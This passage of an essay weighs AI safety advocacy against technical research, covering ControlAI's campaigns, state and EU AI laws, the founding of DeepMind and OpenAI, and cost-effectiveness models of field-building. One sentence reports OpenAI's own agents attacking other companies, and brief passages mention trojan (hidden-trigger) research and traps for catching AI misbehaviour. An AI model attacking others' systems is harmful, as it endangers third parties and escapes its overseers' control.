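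*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* puts the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with that budget and 30% with $500 million, and a footnote describes the figures as mostly "gut feeling". In the discussion, some readers asked why the second estimate was 30% and not 3% or 0.003%. Others pointed out that people in the field often state gut probabilities.

The footnote lists six conditions that must all be met. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 68% to give 10% overall, and at 50% each the overall probability would be 1.6%. Some of the six look much less likely than 68%. Extinction risk from AI has to become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. Then the United States and China have to conclude that a ban serves their interests, or the countries that want one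 have to be strong enough to deter everyone else. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI.

ControlAI is optimistic because almost nobody wants to die. Fights over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because the two sides want opposite things, but Miotti and colleagues argue that everyone's interests align on AI safety. This overlooks that opponents only have to make legislators doubt that the danger is real, or fear losing to China, as President Trump does. Opponents also have money. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million.

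Campaigners also disagree about whether to talk about extinction. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, thinks crowds will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and that extinction risk will get into legislation only through a coalition built on those issues. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects such a coalition to drop extinction risk. He would protect what he sees as the field's two assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Although ControlAI shares his worry about losing focus, it still talks to everyone, but only about extinction, because it thinks people with a general dislike of AI will settle for half-measures.

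ControlAI's signatures show that politicians will sign a blunt warning about AI risk, so Leicht's fear for the field's credibility looks overstated, at least in Parliament. There is less evidence that voters will rank AI safety above their other concerns, and the poll supports McCoy on that point.

### What the laws require

California's SB 1047, the strictest proposal so far, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, which drew on their report. Small advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it.

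SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, to follow it, and to publish a report with each new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must meet all the requirements.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 and the AI bills California enacted in September 2026 are similar. Most of these state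 laws require audits, reports or plans and leave the design of the system to the developer. Developers backed some of them.

The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce any society-wide risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a company to reduce a risk, and, as a last resort, take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers come closest to the F in the adoption rule, because a regulator could use them against an unsafe model even if the paperwork was in order.

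Requiring a plan or report can still lower the risk, because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did, and competitors that would otherwise publish nothing have to publish too. The weakness is that each company writes its own plan. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, but the law would not have stopped the change, because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

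Developers' support for these laws is a mixed sign, because they are most likely to back a law that requires what they already do, and such a law has little effect on them. If developers supported every law that governors didn't veto, persuading officials would change very little about how companies build AI. The EU's powers are the main exception, and nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will use them.

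### What a technical researcher adds

Technical researchers add the least in first meetings with politicians. ControlAI has produced its results with junior staff, and in Canada one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Miotti and colleagues say that a new graduate can learn the work. García Martínez disagrees that technical people are unsuited to it and says that some of her colleagues with research backgrounds do it very well. But if a graduate can do it too, a researcher who switches to full-time briefing achieves only modestly more than a graduate would have in the same job.

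The Canadian briefings led to parliamentary hearings, where researchers were harder to replace. The witnesses included Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and the physicist Max Tegmark. A committee can ask such people whether developers really can't look inside their models, and get an answer from somebody who has tried. Testifying took a researcher a day or two, after the advocate had spent months getting the committee interested. When an advocate has already done that work, testifying is a very good use of a researcher's time.

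Miotti and colleagues report that politicians are not much impressed by an expert who signed a statement once, because they would expect someone who feared everyone would die to keep saying so. Many researchers at AI companies worry in private but say nothing in public, and advocates can't make up for their silence. SB 53 protects some of these researchers if they report catastrophic risks.

Writing the rules takes technical knowledge too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team drafted an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's AI. Drafting such an agreement requires deciding which training runs it covers and how inspectors would recognise them. Bengio chaired the expert group that drafted the section on the gravest risks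 in the EU's code of practice, and developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The EU has also appointed a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

Laws that require reports and tests need people who can tell a good report from a bad one and tests that work. Persuasion therefore depends on technical work that the researcher does first, as it does with safer designs.

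Mass_Driver suggests that researchers who would rather not become advocates follow four weeks of work on a paper with eight hours (5% of that time) spent getting it to someone with the authority to act on it. Few technical papers contain anything a legislator could use, but eight hours is a small amount of time to spend on one that does.

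## How persuasion can do harm

People who work on AI safety have many regrets about how their field has tried to persuade others. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, held with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each expert whether the safety community had made any big mistakes. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

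| Complaint | Experts who raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Too insular, with few allies outside the field | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |
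| Neglect of the public and of government | 3 |

These counts are minimums, because the interviewer counted only the experts who brought a subject up. Several experts criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer. All 17 already believed to some degree that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so the sample includes nobody the field had put off altogether.

One complaint is that a campaign can do harm by succeeding. Nora Belrose argued that a pause in AI development would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models, make progress more sudden once the pause ended, and push capabilities research to places with looser rules. Dario Amodei responded in 2026 that models had become good enough to learn from, which addresses her first point but not the other two.

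### Warning people about AI also advertises it

Anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity first has to convince people that AI could be that powerful. In an online discussion of outreach, one participant worried that this might start an arms race, since governments did not yet have large teams hiring all the talent. Another replied that far more people care about AI in general than about its risks, so safety advocates add little to the excitement. That reply is good once everybody is talking about AI, but much weaker for the years around 2010, when few people with money took human-level AI seriously.

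Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, Legg is on record as largely motivated by AI safety, but his belief that AGI was coming had another source. He told TIME that his forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 dates from his time as a software engineer, when he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He took the idea seriously enough to begin a doctorate in 2003, before Yudkowsky had started blogging. Hassabis seems to have been moved mostly by science. *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes him as wanting to surpass Newton and Einstein.

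The safety community also helped DeepMind raise money. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at Yudkowsky's annual conference and won his backing there. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gives to AI safety, invested too, but he says in a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund skipped the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. Without this help, Hassabis might have found another investor, perhaps a year or two later. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's work on AGI safety.

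Safety arguments played a much clearer part in the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and they spent weeks discussing their fears about AI before they co-founded the company in 2015, according to Fortune (2026). That May, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In a longer version in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get start-up-like pay.

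Musk tells a similar story. In 2026 he testified that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that this is why OpenAI exists. Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission, so he had a reason to stress that mission. But emails from OpenAI's early years, which weren't written for a court, show the same fear. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk on DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

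OpenAI might not have started without Musk's fear of AI in the wrong hands. Altman's email assumes that somebody would build AGI whatever he did, and Google was already trying. Yet Altman has also said that in 2014 AGI was so far outside the mainstream that people were afraid to talk to him about it (Fortune, 2025). Musk claims that OpenAI would not exist without him, since he supplied the idea, the name, the key recruits and all the early money (The Decoder). He is boasting, but a project that so few people would take on probably did need somebody with an unusual motive like his.

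Without OpenAI, others would presumably have built large language models eventually, because Google researchers had invented the Transformer. The most likely effects of founding OpenAI were therefore earlier powerful AI and more companies competing to build it. In the racing model, extra rivals make every team less careful. The rivalry began at once, when Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's recruits. Researchers who thought OpenAI was too careless about safety later left and founded Anthropic, another competitor.

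Daniel Filan, one of FAR.AI's interviewees, compared this to finding that people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might still have been good overall, because ChatGPT gave the world experience of AI and drew policymakers' attention to it. Yoshua Bengio says that ChatGPT made him reconsider, which gives some support to Bernardi's view.

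### A bad first argument

Safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a worried person who accuses a capabilities researcher of hastening the apocalypse and tells them to join the other side. The researcher tells the accuser to go away. When somebody later offers a better argument, the researcher dismisses it as the same stupid argument they heard before. Byrnes recommends treating such researchers as future allies and saving blunt criticism for people who already accept the danger.

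An argument can also fail because the person making it gets something wrong that the listener knows well. In 2012, a commenter on *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* told the Singularity Institute that, of all its plans, this outreach could do the most harm, by linking the safety concern with "crankery". The commenter complained that people around the institute used advanced ideas they did not fully understand, which impresses people who understand them even less, but a competent expert notices and stops listening. The commenter's example was an argument about quantum mechanics, though others in the thread defended the physics. Another commenter suggested starting with a few sympathetic AI researchers, who could correct the institute's mistakes and tell it how to persuade their colleagues.

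In a later discussion of how to reach AI researchers, someone who claimed to be one explained why the usual approach didn't work. They had read the arguments, including Bostrom's book, and found them naive about how hard it is to make any software work. They wanted to see a realistic system do something dangerous, suggested planting traps in test environments to see whether an AI would misbehave, and asked advocates not to waste researchers' time until they had such results. The comment came from a shared anonymous account, so nobody can check who wrote it. But Vael Gates's 28 researchers also asked for empirical evidence, and Apollo Research now runs tests much like those the commenter suggested.

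80,000 Hours says in its guide that people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes them curious. It concedes that people who don't get involved are hard to survey, and that the most capable listeners may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

Whether a clumsy talk does net harm depends on what would have happened to its listeners later. Suppose the talk convinces g people and hardens h others against the subject, and that each of them would otherwise have had a chance q of being convinced by somebody else. The net gain is

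g × (1 − q) − h × q.

If each listener has a 10% chance (q) of being convinced later anyway, a talk that convinces one person and permanently hardens ten gains an expected 0.9 supporters and loses 1, a small net loss. If q is 2%, it gains 0.98 and loses 0.2, a net gain of 0.78. So poor outreach does the most harm when better evidence is about to arrive, because the hardened listeners would probably have come round on their own. This is a reason for a researcher to wait a few months for a good experiment instead of arguing from theory now.

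FAR.AI's interviewees disagreed about tone. Four thought that some voices, including Yudkowsky and PauseAI, were too extreme, and they found Yudkowsky too confident of disaster. David Krueger thought that the field was too timid about using phrases such as "AI might take over", which get attention and make the worry clear. The best tone may depend on the audience, since British parliamentarians signed a statement about extinction while machine-learning researchers disliked readings that relied on fear.

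### Concern that changes nothing

Some people learn to talk like safety researchers but carry on as before. Marius Hobbhahn saw academics relabel existing projects as safety work, which does little harm beyond wasting money. It is more dangerous when a company does this, because officials and customers may trust the company more and put less pressure on it. If so, the person who taught its executives to talk about safety has made it harder to pass a law.

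OpenAI's early history is the closest thing to evidence. Its founders presented it as an alternative to Google that would keep one company from monopolising powerful AI. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that, according to testimony and internal documents, power struggles soon consumed them. In 2017 OpenAI's executives worried that Musk "could become a dictator", and Musk later suggested merging the organisation into Tesla. This shows that sincere fears and personal ambition can go together, but not that the fears were faked. OpenAI has since stopped training runs for safety reasons, though only after its own agents had attacked other companies.

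Richard Ngo told FAR.AI that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the safety movement's stated motives, because the movement itself raises money, seeks influence in companies and governments, and keeps some information secret. A persuader can learn nothing from a company's words about w, the weight that the company gives to risk in the adoption rule, but can learn more from the largest sacrifice it has made for safety when nobody forced it to.

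Even insincere public statements can be useful, because critics can hold the speaker to them. Because Anthropic had made promises, critics could complain that it dropped its pledge to pause, or that it gave its evaluators less access than promised. A specific promise with a date is therefore more useful to a persuader than an expression of worry. Krueger draws a comparison with climate change, where scientists have agreed for 40 or 50 years but governments still haven't taken effective action together.

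### Taking sides

If voters come to see AI safety as the cause of one political party, the other may oppose it for that reason. 80,000 Hours reports the criticism that the field has slowed political cooperation by associating itself with liberal politics, but gives no evidence for or against it. Ben Cottier told FAR.AI that polarisation "leads to less action". He wanted advocates to show more empathy and look for compromises, for instance with people who want AI models to be open.

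The loss can be large where a law needs votes from both parties. Most bills in the American Senate need 60 of 100 votes, so a safety bill with 35 supporters in one party and 25 in the other would pass. If a partisan campaign won ten more supporters in the first party but lost twenty in the second, the bill would have 50 supporters and fail.

There is little sign that this has happened in Britain, where MPs from three parties proposed the amendment on shutting down dangerous AI. In the United States, President Trump has called the fear of AI a "hoax". He has also made clear that he wants to win the AI race, so his opposition may have little to do with who else supports safety.

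Another piece of advice from the interviews makes partisanship harder to avoid. Eight of the experts thought the field too insular, and Gleave wanted it to ally with people who work on AI ethics, because both groups want many of the same things, such as independent audits and more testing. But AI ethics is partly about racism and sexism, which divide American parties more than extinction does. An alliance built around audits would carry less risk of partisanship than one built around everything the partners believe.

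### Careers that go the wrong way

Recruiters can also draw people away from work where they would do more good. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader had met dozens of people in other good causes who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills, and saw no reason why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Someone replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk, and that Kairos words its decision emails to nudge some applicants towards other options. Both could be right, since a few people may do excellent work after switching even if many others should have stayed where they were.

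Filan noticed newcomers looking for the officially approved way to get involved. Four interviewees thought people in the field defer too much to a handful of leaders. If the leaders are wrong about which work matters, recruitment spreads the mistake, and the recruits are less likely to point it out.

Recruits may also end up building more powerful AI. In the October 2024 MATS alumni survey, only one of 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on capabilities, but alumni who had left safety had less reason to reply. A later comment, apparently from MATS, gives eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, based on tracking careers over time. That is a much higher share in capabilities than the survey suggested.

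Even if the higher share is correct, there may be no net harm. Another reader pointed out that safety is the smaller field, so a recruit adds more to it than to capabilities. The commenter apparently from MATS estimates that one additional safety researcher makes up for about 100 additional capabilities researchers, and calls ten a reasonable guess too. By either estimate, MATS does far more good than harm. In a further reply, a reader objected that some "safety" jobs also speed up AI, by making today's systems behave well enough to sell without solving the problem for stronger ones. The same dispute arises over reinforcement learning from human feedback. Counting jobs also treats every recruit as average, but the founding of OpenAI suggests that one or two exceptional people cause much of the harm.

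### Whether the good outweighs the harm

Suppose that each ordinary recruit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so that a thousand recruits lower it by one percentage point. Let f be the chance that a recruit founds a major rival developer, and H the amount by which such a rival raises the chance of catastrophe. The harm cancels the benefit when

f = 0.00001 / H.

| A new rival raises the risk by | Chance per recruit that cancels the benefit |
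|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 1 in 200 |
| 2 percentage points | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 percentage points | 1 in 10,000 |

Safety concerns played some part in founding three leading companies, and the field had a little over a thousand people by 2025. If safety arguments were responsible for all three companies, then under the middle row's assumptions the thousand people lower the risk by one point and the companies raise it by six. If there was a nine in ten chance that each company, or one just like it, would have existed anyway, the companies add only 0.6 points, and the net effect is a 0.4-point reduction in risk. These inputs are invented, and a company founded by worried people might lower the risk by being more careful than the rival it displaces. But reasonable people's estimates of how likely such companies were to exist anyway differ enough to change whether the net effect is harmful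 or helpful.

80,000 Hours responds to the concern about harm mainly by saying that bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones. It argues that field-building mostly prompts people to think about their careers, and that people tend to ignore advice that doesn't suit them. This is probably true of ordinary cases, but it doesn't answer the argument in the table, where one bad outcome in 2,000 is enough to offset the good ones.

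Asya Bergal accepts that this work can misrepresent ideas, alienate possible allies and empower people who make things worse. She counts Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who had been a large donor to effective altruism, among the harms. But her best guess is that the groups working on catastrophic risk have done far more good than harm. When a reader raised DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, she replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it for everybody now working on the risks. She thinks a world without the movement would have gained little time and would face the same dangers more blindly.

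Her argument rests on an overall impression of the field's record, which she says she is not setting out in detail, and on a guess about a world nobody can observe. She also works for the foundation that pays for much of the recruitment, including 80,000 Hours. Neither answer includes a count of harms. Another participant, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that costs and benefits should be counted equally broadly, but still thought it "pretty plausible" that the net effect has been strongly negative. He thinks some recruitment is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining power, or into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

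Bergal's better point is about the future. So much money now goes into AI for other reasons that one more safety course will hardly speed up AI development, and anyone with Altman's ambitions today could easily find people willing to talk to him. For most of the persuasion a researcher might do, f is probably much smaller than it was in 2015.

Persuading governments may do harm, because telling officials that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power gives them a reason to build it first. Einstein's letter about uranium gave President Roosevelt a similar reason to build the atomic bomb. Researchers who brief officials can reduce this risk by focusing on evidence that developers lose control of their own systems, since being first to build a machine that nobody controls would not give a country that power.

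## Comparing persuasion with direct technical work

Time that a safety researcher spends persuading people is time taken from research, so a fair comparison has to measure both in the same unit, and field-builders usually use hours of safety work. 80,000 Hours argues that one hour of good field-building can enable many hours of direct work. People in the field call the hours gained per hour spent the multiplier.

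Asya Bergal gives the simplest version of the argument for persuasion in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. A researcher could spend a little time on direct work, or use the same time to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's career. If the friend agrees, the researcher nearly doubles what their own career would have achieved. Bergal calls this case naive because it depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easily equally talented people change course.

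### The multiplier

Nobody can be sure that the friend will switch, so the formula needs a probability. Suppose a researcher spends *t* hours trying to persuade *n* people. Let *p* be the counterfactual chance that each of them moves into safety work because of the attempt, *h* the useful working hours each has left after moving, and *q* the quality of those hours compared with the researcher's own. The attempt gains

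n × p × h × q

hours of work as good as the researcher's. The multiplier is that number divided by *t*, and persuasion beats research when it is above 1.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher spends ten hours talking with one student, which raises the student's chance of going into safety by 2 percentage points. The student would have 6,000 useful hours left, or three years of full-time work, and their work would be half as good as the researcher's. The expected gain is 0.02 × 6,000 × 0.5 = 60 hours of the researcher's work, six times the time spent. If the student had only 1,000 useful hours left, the expected gain would be 10 hours, the same as the researcher spent.

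The answer depends heavily on *p*, which is very hard to learn from experience. With 6,000 hours left, the ten hours are worthwhile if *p* is above a third of a percentage point, and with 1,000 hours left it has to be above 2 points. If *p* is 2 points, a researcher who gave ten hours to each of 50 students, a quarter of a working year in all, would expect one of them to switch but would have about a 36% chance of seeing none switch. So researchers can't determine *p* from their own impressions of how persuasive they are. Larger programmes could measure it, but mostly haven't.

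The value of *q* can also mislead. If a runner-up would have done the student's job 80% as well but then leaves the field, as in the BlueDot illustration, the 60 hours shrink to 12. The researcher's own ability matters just as much. Work half as good as an ordinary researcher's may be only a twentieth as good as an outstanding researcher's. For the outstanding researcher, the same ten hours of persuasion gain six hours of work at their own level, so direct work would have been a better use of the time.

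The formula covers only people who go on to do safety research. A manager who adopts a safer design or an official who writes a good rule may do no research, so in those cases persuasion and technical work have to be compared by how much each reduces risk, using something like the chain of probabilities or the adoption rule.

### The QARY model

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned a much more detailed version of this calculation. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies it to events at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year (2,000 hours) of research by a research scientist who

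- has average ability for the machine-learning field,
- is at peak productivity and stays in AI,
- does the work now and not later,
- works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

The modellers then weight everybody else's hours up or down. A professor's hour counts as ten scientist hours, and an engineer's or a PhD student's as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, counts ten times as much as adversarial robustness. Each participant in a programme produces

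QARYs = e × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ l(t) × r(t) × y(t) × d(t) × s(t) dt,

where *e* is the weight for the kind of job, *a* is ability, *l* is the share of working time spent on research, *r* is the relevance of the topic, *y* is productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* is a discount for research that comes later, and *s* is the chance that the person is still in AI after *t* years. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

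| Spending | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One year of a scientist's research | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years of a PhD student's research | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, a dollar spent on the social produces about 170 times as much safety research as a dollar spent on research.

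#### How a social comes to be worth 150 years

The modellers published the result after each step, so the inputs can be inferred. About 300 people attend the social, and they count as roughly 670 scientists because each professor counts as more than one. The social raises the relevance of their research by about 0.05, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. If that rise lasted for sixty years, it would be worth 670 × 0.05 × 60, or about 2,000 QARYs (the published figure is 2,100). Falling productivity, people leaving AI and the discount for later research then cut the total by a factor of 14, to 150.

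A rise of 0.05 is equivalent to one attendee in 200 moving permanently from irrelevant research to trojans, or three or four scientists across the whole social. The modellers counted people as attending if they stayed for more than five minutes. On average, the social produces half a QARY, or a thousand hours of research, per attendee.

The modellers assume that the scientist in the fourth row is very productive. This person is ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher and works on trojans, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs in a year before small deductions. The scientist produces about 170 times as many QARYs as a guest at the social but costs about 29,000 times as much ($500,000 against $17), so the social produces about 170 times as many QARYs per dollar. That advantage comes from the very low cost per guest and a guess about how much a party changes what people work on.

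Little evidence supports the guess. The modellers asked practitioners what they believed about participants' research, then adjusted the answers until they were consistent. They call this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and suggest comparing participants' publications before and after an event with those of a control group. They describe their inputs in general as first-pass guesses.

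#### A weaker effect

Suppose everything in the model is right except the size of the change in people's research.

| Effect on people's research | Social, QARYs per $1 million | Workshop, QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 29,000 | 3,300 |
| 10 times weaker | 2,900 | 330 |
| 100 times weaker | 290 | 33 |
| 1,000 times weaker | 29 | 3.3 |

The workshop would fall below the scientist's 170 if its effect were about 20 times weaker, which is plausible. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people they had persuaded, about an eighteenth of the human persuaders' effect remained after ten months. They measured strangers' opinions on public policy, not researchers' choice of topic, but a similar fade would leave the workshop about level with the scientist. The social would still be about nine times ahead. It would lose its lead only if fifty socials led to just one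 scientist permanently changing topic.

I expect most readers to find that more believable than three or four per social, and it is enough to justify holding the social. It doesn't justify a career in running socials, because there are only so many conferences and a second party at the same one would draw mostly the same guests. The modellers warn that socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes. The $5,200 is equivalent to about 21 hours of the scientist's work. A researcher can organise the party and return to research the same week.

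The comparison also depends on what the researcher would otherwise be doing. The modellers rate research on power aversion, which means training AI systems not to seek power, as 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the scientist worked on that instead of trojans, a year of research would produce about 1,700 QARYs per $1 million, which would beat the workshop if the workshop's effect were half what the modellers assumed or less. They acknowledge that two plausible views about relevance can change a programme's estimated impact more than a thousandfold, which is larger than the gap between the social and the scientist.

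Programmes for students do worse. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses the same method and the same scientist for comparison.

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 4.7 |

Only the stipends have a higher estimate than the scientist's 170. The Atlas figure is harsh, since the fellowship had broader aims than safety research and the modellers had not discussed their inputs with its main organisers. Still, the estimates for field-building run from 4.7 to 29,000, a factor of about 6,000, so the category is too broad to compare with research. A researcher has to compare a particular activity with a particular project.

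### Whether new hires should switch

Bergal thinks that many marginal hires at the larger safety organisations, including Apollo Research, Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding a field-building organisation or joining one early. (A marginal hire is someone the organisation almost didn't hire.) She offers this as an intuition and admits that she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work.

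Bergal's intuition comes from her experience as a grantmaker. In 2021 she split her time equally between technical research grants and field-building grants, then moved entirely to field-building because she thought that team had several times the impact, perhaps ten times. She now thinks this advantage has narrowed because opportunities in technical grantmaking are significantly better than they were then, but she still considers field-building massively underrated. She was also comparing grants, and a grant that pays for a whole programme may be a better use of money than a research grant even if most researchers would make poor programme directors.

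Her claim applies only to people who could run something, and she looks for those who are entrepreneurial, good with people, strong at operations or good at explaining the subject. It doesn't imply that the best researchers should leave research, or that a researcher would do any good by giving a few more talks.

Two leaders of Redwood, a research organisation, largely agreed with her. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, thought field-building was underrated and that too few people did it, but he put more weight on researchers spending more of their time on it while continuing their research, because he thought each activity helped the other. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, didn't know how many of the new hires could do what Bergal described, but he thought those who could should strongly consider it.

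Shlegeris compared Redwood with MATS, which he saw as taking a different approach to getting more technical safety research done. He was very unsure which had worked better. He thought a rule of thumb that would have kept people from joining MATS early on had turned out badly. He encourages Redwood's staff to spend some time on field-building and plans to do a lot of it himself.

Their agreement is some evidence for Bergal's view, since Redwood would lose staff if people took her advice. But Bergal chose whom to ask, neither man gave numbers, and the other two endorsements she printed came from colleagues at her own foundation.

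Greenblatt's version is also easier to defend than Bergal's. A researcher who gives up an afternoon a week loses little if that is a mistake, but one who leaves research may find it hard to return. 80,000 Hours, which strongly recommends field-building, concedes that people move from direct work to field-building more easily than the other way. One reader of Bergal's essay proposed that her foundation insure people against this risk by promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone who tried field-building, failed and couldn't find another decent job. The reader expected the foundation to pay out rarely.

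### What shifts the balance

#### The first hours are the best

Even a high multiplier can justify only a small amount of persuasion, because a researcher runs out of good opportunities. If the first ten hours go to a colleague who already half agrees and have a multiplier of 6, and every further ten hours are half as productive as the ten before, the fourth ten hours have a multiplier of 0.75 and are less productive than direct technical work.

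| Hours of persuasion | Hours of safety work gained |
|---|---|
| First 10 | 60 |
| Next 10 | 30 |
| Next 10 | 15 |
| Next 10 | 7.5 |

The researcher should stop after 30 hours, or 1.5% of a working year, even though the average multiplier over those 30 hours is 3.5. Averages from successful programmes are therefore a poor guide to the value of the next hour. Returns to research also diminish, but usually more slowly for one person, since a full-time project can take a year.

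#### Who else could do it

A retreat for students may take 100 hours to organise. A good organiser with no research skills could do it as well as a researcher, or better, without giving up any research. The researcher can instead add a few hours of conversation with the students, of the kind that Adam Kaufman thinks led to his job at Redwood. Those few hours may have a very high multiplier, while the 100 hours of organising would have a low one if the researcher did them.

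This division of labour only works if someone else organises the retreat, and good organisers are scarce. If none is available, the retreat will happen only if the researcher spends the hundred hours on it, so those hours have a much larger counterfactual effect.

#### Whether the research is worth much

One commenter on Bergal's essay thought that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research and most of it by helping others understand what is happening with AI and what could be done about it. The commenter considered most current alignment work useless, like most work in any field, and thought one more piece of it was quite unlikely to make a big difference.

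A low opinion of research favours persuading developers and officials, or recruiting people for policy and communication. It gives no reason to recruit more researchers, because the multiplier compares the research hours a recruit adds with the research hours the persuader gives up. If research is worth a tenth of what people think, both lose value in the same proportion and the multiplier doesn't change.

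Neglecting technical work also weakens persuasion indirectly. Another commenter pointed out that newcomers who can't contribute to research get fewer opportunities because mentors gain nothing from working with them. A developer who agrees to use a safer design also can't do so until someone has invented one.

#### Research that persuades

Good research often changes minds too. Bergal accepts that direct work can build the field by producing evidence that there is important work to do. 80,000 Hours adds that an academic can spend most of their time on research and still train dozens of students. It also says that drafting SB 1047 probably introduced many policymakers to the subject, although the bill failed.

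To allow for this, let *s* be the hours of other people's safety work that an hour of research brings about. An hour of persuasion then has to bring about more than 1 + *s* hours of safety work, instead of more than 1, to be the better use of time. If *s* is a half, ten hours of research are worth fifteen, so persuading the student with 1,000 hours left no longer breaks even. The sceptics in the forecasting project expected a demonstration in a real system to change their views more than any argument would, so *s* is probably highest for experiments that show a danger plainly. It may be close to zero for a technical refinement that only specialists will read.

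Money can help produce the same effect. At the NeurIPS workshop, the Center for AI Safety gave awards to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers. The modellers thought this might have slightly shifted entrants' later research. Writing such an analysis at least requires a researcher to think about the subject for longer than a casual conversation would.

#### How much time is left

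Timelines affect the value of persuasion more than the value of research, because a researcher can contribute now, while a recruit has to train first. The table assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

| Years in which human safety work still matters | Useful hours from a student who needs a year's training | Useful hours from an engineer who needs three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
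| 1 | 0 | 1,500 |

The student's value falls by five sixths between the first row and the second, and the engineer's by two thirds. Many recruits do useful work within a year, as Bergal says, and a reader of her essay said the same of a few high-school students. Such quick training helps if four years are left. With one year left, only people who need almost no training are worth recruiting, and they are the hardest to persuade.

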